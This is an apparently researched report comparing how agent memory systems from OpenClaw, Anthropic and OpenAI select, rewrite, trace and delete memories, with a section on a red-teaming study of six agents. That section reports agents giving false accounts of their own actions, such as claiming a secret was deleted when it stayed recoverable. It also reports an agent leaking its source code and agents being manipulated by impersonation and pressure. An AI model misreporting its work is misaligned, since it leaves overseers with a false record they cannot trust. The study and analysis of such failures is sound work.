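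OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion* describes how a safeguard can stop the agent's long-term memory from loading after the owner corrects a line of MEMORY.md in a text editor. OpenClaw keeps a single trust record for the whole file, and after the correction that record still describes the old version. The next time the agent edits the file with its usual tools, the software finds the mismatch, marks the file as untrusted and stops loading it automatically. Later edits do not clear the mark. The agent then begins its sessions without its long-term memory, and the only signs are a line in a log and a warning in a diagnostic report.

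### Claude's dreams

Anthropic also uses the word "dreaming", but for a different process in Claude Managed Agents, a service on which companies build and run their own agents. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents 'dream'* (2026) reported the launch of dreaming on 6 May 2026, and the feature remains a research preview.

Anthropic's *Dreams* describes how dreaming revises an agent's memory. A developer supplies one memory store and transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions. A Claude model reads them, merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value, and looks for patterns that the agent had not written down. This takes from minutes to a few hours. The model writes the result to a new store and leaves the old store and the transcripts unchanged, so a developer who dislikes the new store can delete it and keep using the old one. According to Anthropic's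 *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), developers can also let dreaming update the memory without review.

Anthropic describes no scoring formula. What counts as important depends on the model and any instructions from the developer. This helps with rare events. A model that reads the transcript can recognize that deleting a live table is serious even if no search has ever returned the episode, and it can detect a failure that the agent left out of its notes. But the model's choices are harder to predict. Anthropic's sample instruction tells the model to concentrate on coding style and "ignore one-off debugging notes". The deletion could easily count as one, and a developer who copied the sample might unintentionally lose the episode from the new store.

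Replacing old values with new ones works better for preferences than for history. If the live database has moved, the agent needs the new address for its next task, but to explain why it connected to the wrong database in March, it needs the address it had on file then. That address is still in the old store, but it is useful only if someone keeps that store and knows to look there.

Errors may build up over repeated dreams, because each dream will usually take the previous dream's store as input. Zhang and colleagues found that lessons got worse when models based new ones on faulty old ones. Fresh transcripts should help, because the model can check the store against what happened. But an agent with ten sessions a day reaches the limit of 100 transcripts in ten days. If each dream covers only the latest sessions, anything older survives only in the wording that previous dreams gave it. Nobody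 appears to have published a test of whether a store gets worse over dozens of dreams.

### ChatGPT's memory

ChatGPT's memory is mainly about the user, so it isn't autobiographical in Yoshizawa and Kanai's sense. It is still relevant because OpenAI also has to choose what to keep from years of conversations with hundreds of millions of people.

The first version of OpenAI's memory system, in April 2024, kept a list of saved memories. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that this version relied on strong cues, such as a user saying "remember", and that the entries became outdated. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, also called dreaming, that draws on past conversations without the user having to ask. A more capable version of this process followed in June 2026 and is now the basis of the whole system. It continually rewrites a broad picture of the user, who can read and correct a summary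 of it.

The new version also changes memories as time passes. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". This fixes a fault in the older system, which might keep recommending restaurants in Singapore after the user had flown home. But if the software makes the change from the date alone, it will record a cancelled trip as one that happened. The same step would be riskier in an agent's record of its own work, where "I will run the backup tonight" could become "I ran the backup".

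Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the results of OpenAI's own tests. From the 2025 system to the 2026 one, recall of facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy over time from 52.2% to 75.1%. Accuracy over time, which the rewriting targets, improved most, but the new system still fails about a quarter of those tests. The tests concern facts about users, so they are weak evidence of how well an agent would remember its own actions.

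### Tracing, restoring and deleting memories

The table compares what each company says about its system.

| | OpenClaw | Claude's dreams | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What selects | A formula, then a model | A model, with optional instructions | A background process |
| The previous record | The software saves a copy and replaces the file | Stays unchanged beside the new store | The summary changes continually |
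| What a person can trace | The file and lines behind an entry | The agent and session behind a change | Some of the sources behind a reply |
| What can outlast a deletion | Transcripts and untracked paraphrases | Transcripts, until someone deletes them | The original chat, or a memory saved from it |

Of the systems covered here, ChatGPT lets users see the least of its memory. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the memory summary may leave out details and that the sources shown under a reply may not include everything that influenced it, so users can correct the summary but cannot check everything the system may draw on. An option called "Don't mention this again" reduces how often a subject comes up without deleting anything. To remove a fact completely, a user may have to delete it from the summary, the saved memories, the original chat, any files and any connected apps.

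Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log of every change to Claude's memory stores, including the agent and session responsible. Developers can return to an earlier version or remove sensitive text from the history. i-SCOOP adds that the service keeps versions for 30 days, and recent ones for longer, and that no single command restores a version, so the developer has to fetch the old text and write it back. If an error is discovered months later, the version from before it may be gone.

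OpenClaw added its strongest memory controls only recently. Its *Memory provenance plan* (2026), which the project accepted on 25 August, states that the built-in memory could not yet guarantee that it would exclude a particular source or that anyone could check a deletion. A newer command removes the memories that came from a chosen session and stops the software from reading that session again. To make this possible, the software records where each tracked entry came from and carries that information over when entries merge. The model never handles these records, so it cannot lose or invent them.

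Deletion by session can remove more than the owner intended. Suppose the coding agent's lesson about checking the connection came from three separate sessions, one with the deleted table and two with near misses. If the owner deletes the session with the accident, perhaps because it contained customers' names, the whole lesson goes, even though the other two sessions still support it. OpenClaw chose to delete the whole lesson rather than ask a model to remove one source's contribution from a merged sentence. This is safer for privacy, but the agent may lose a warning it still needs. The command can also remove less than the owner intended, since it misses paraphrases that the software never tracked and notes that somebody wrote by hand.

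Research offers designers little help here. The survey by Ding and colleagues found far less work on forgetting than on retrieval, and no widely used write rule that uses an entry's source. OpenClaw's rule does, so in this respect a product has gone further than most of the research. The companies' documents describe what the safeguards are for, but not how often they catch a bad entry, reject a good one or leave something behind after a deletion.

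### Six agents over two weeks

*Agents of Chaos* gives an independent account of OpenClaw agents in use. In February 2026, twenty researchers spent two weeks with six agents that had their own email accounts, files and chat channels. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers tried to make the agents fail and wrote up eleven representative cases.

Several agents gave false accounts of their own actions. One, called Ash, reset its email account and reported that it had deleted a secret, although anyone with access could still recover the data. It also announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but replied again whenever somebody new addressed it. Shapira and colleagues point out that a false report of an agent's own actions does more harm than an ordinary wrong answer, because it creates a false record that people and agents may rely on later.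 In OpenClaw, Ash's report of the deletion would count as the agent's own text, so the check on origin would accept it.

In another case, an agent read its own earlier messages in a shared channel, mistook them for messages from a second copy of itself, and began posting its source code to compare with the supposed copy. The record was accurate and readable, but the agent did not recognise it as its own. In effect, the agent did to itself what the experimenter does in Yoshizawa and Kanai's reassignment test. Reliably labelling each message with its author might have prevented the confusion, which makes provenance useful for more than security.

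People can also pressure an agent into changing its record. After Ash published researchers' names without their consent, one of the researchers rejected each of its apologies as insufficient. Ash offered larger and larger concessions, including deleting memories and finally promising to leave the server. The selection rules in OpenClaw's nightly process would have no effect in such a case, because the agent can edit its files directly.

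The study also contains an example of shared memories helping. The same researcher had asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When the two later posted summaries of their recent activity, Doug recognised the pattern and warned Mira, who wrote down a lesson and decided to refuse such requests in future. Anthropic gives a similar reason for dreaming across several agents' sessions, saying it can reveal patterns a single agent would miss. But agreement between agents can be weak evidence. When another researcher emailed both agents, pretending to be their owner, they correctly rejected the email, but they checked its claim by asking the chat account that the email said an impostor had taken over. Each then treated the other's agreement as confirmation.

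These cases show that the failures can happen but don't establish how often. The researchers were looking for failures and studied only six agents, and faults in OpenClaw often kept scheduled tasks from running. Two weeks is too short to show how a long-term memory changes over months. The study also predates several of OpenClaw's current safeguards, although those would not have corrected Ash's false report.

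### What companies report

Anthropic's customers report the most impressive figures. The retailer Rakuten reports that agents with memory made 97% fewer errors on their first attempt, at 27% lower cost. Wisedocs reports that it verifies documents 30% faster. The legal software company Harvey reports that completion rates in its own tests rose about sixfold with dreaming.

Anthropic published these figures in its product announcements without giving the number of tasks, the definition of an error or the details of the comparison. If Harvey's completion rate rose sixfold, its agents must have completed no more than about 17% of the tasks before, since the rate cannot exceed 100%. According to the announcement, the agents remembered workarounds for particular file types and patterns in using particular tools. A few good notes could plausibly produce such a gain in an agent that keeps failing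 for the same few reasons, but an agent that already completes most of its tasks cannot improve that much.

The figures plausibly show that memory helped these companies with repetitive work, but they don't help a designer choose between rules for selecting memories, because they include no comparison of such rules. A plain log with a good search might have done as well, as it did in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues. The announcements also give figures only for successes and speed, so they don't show whether the agents' accounts of their own failures were kept in memory.
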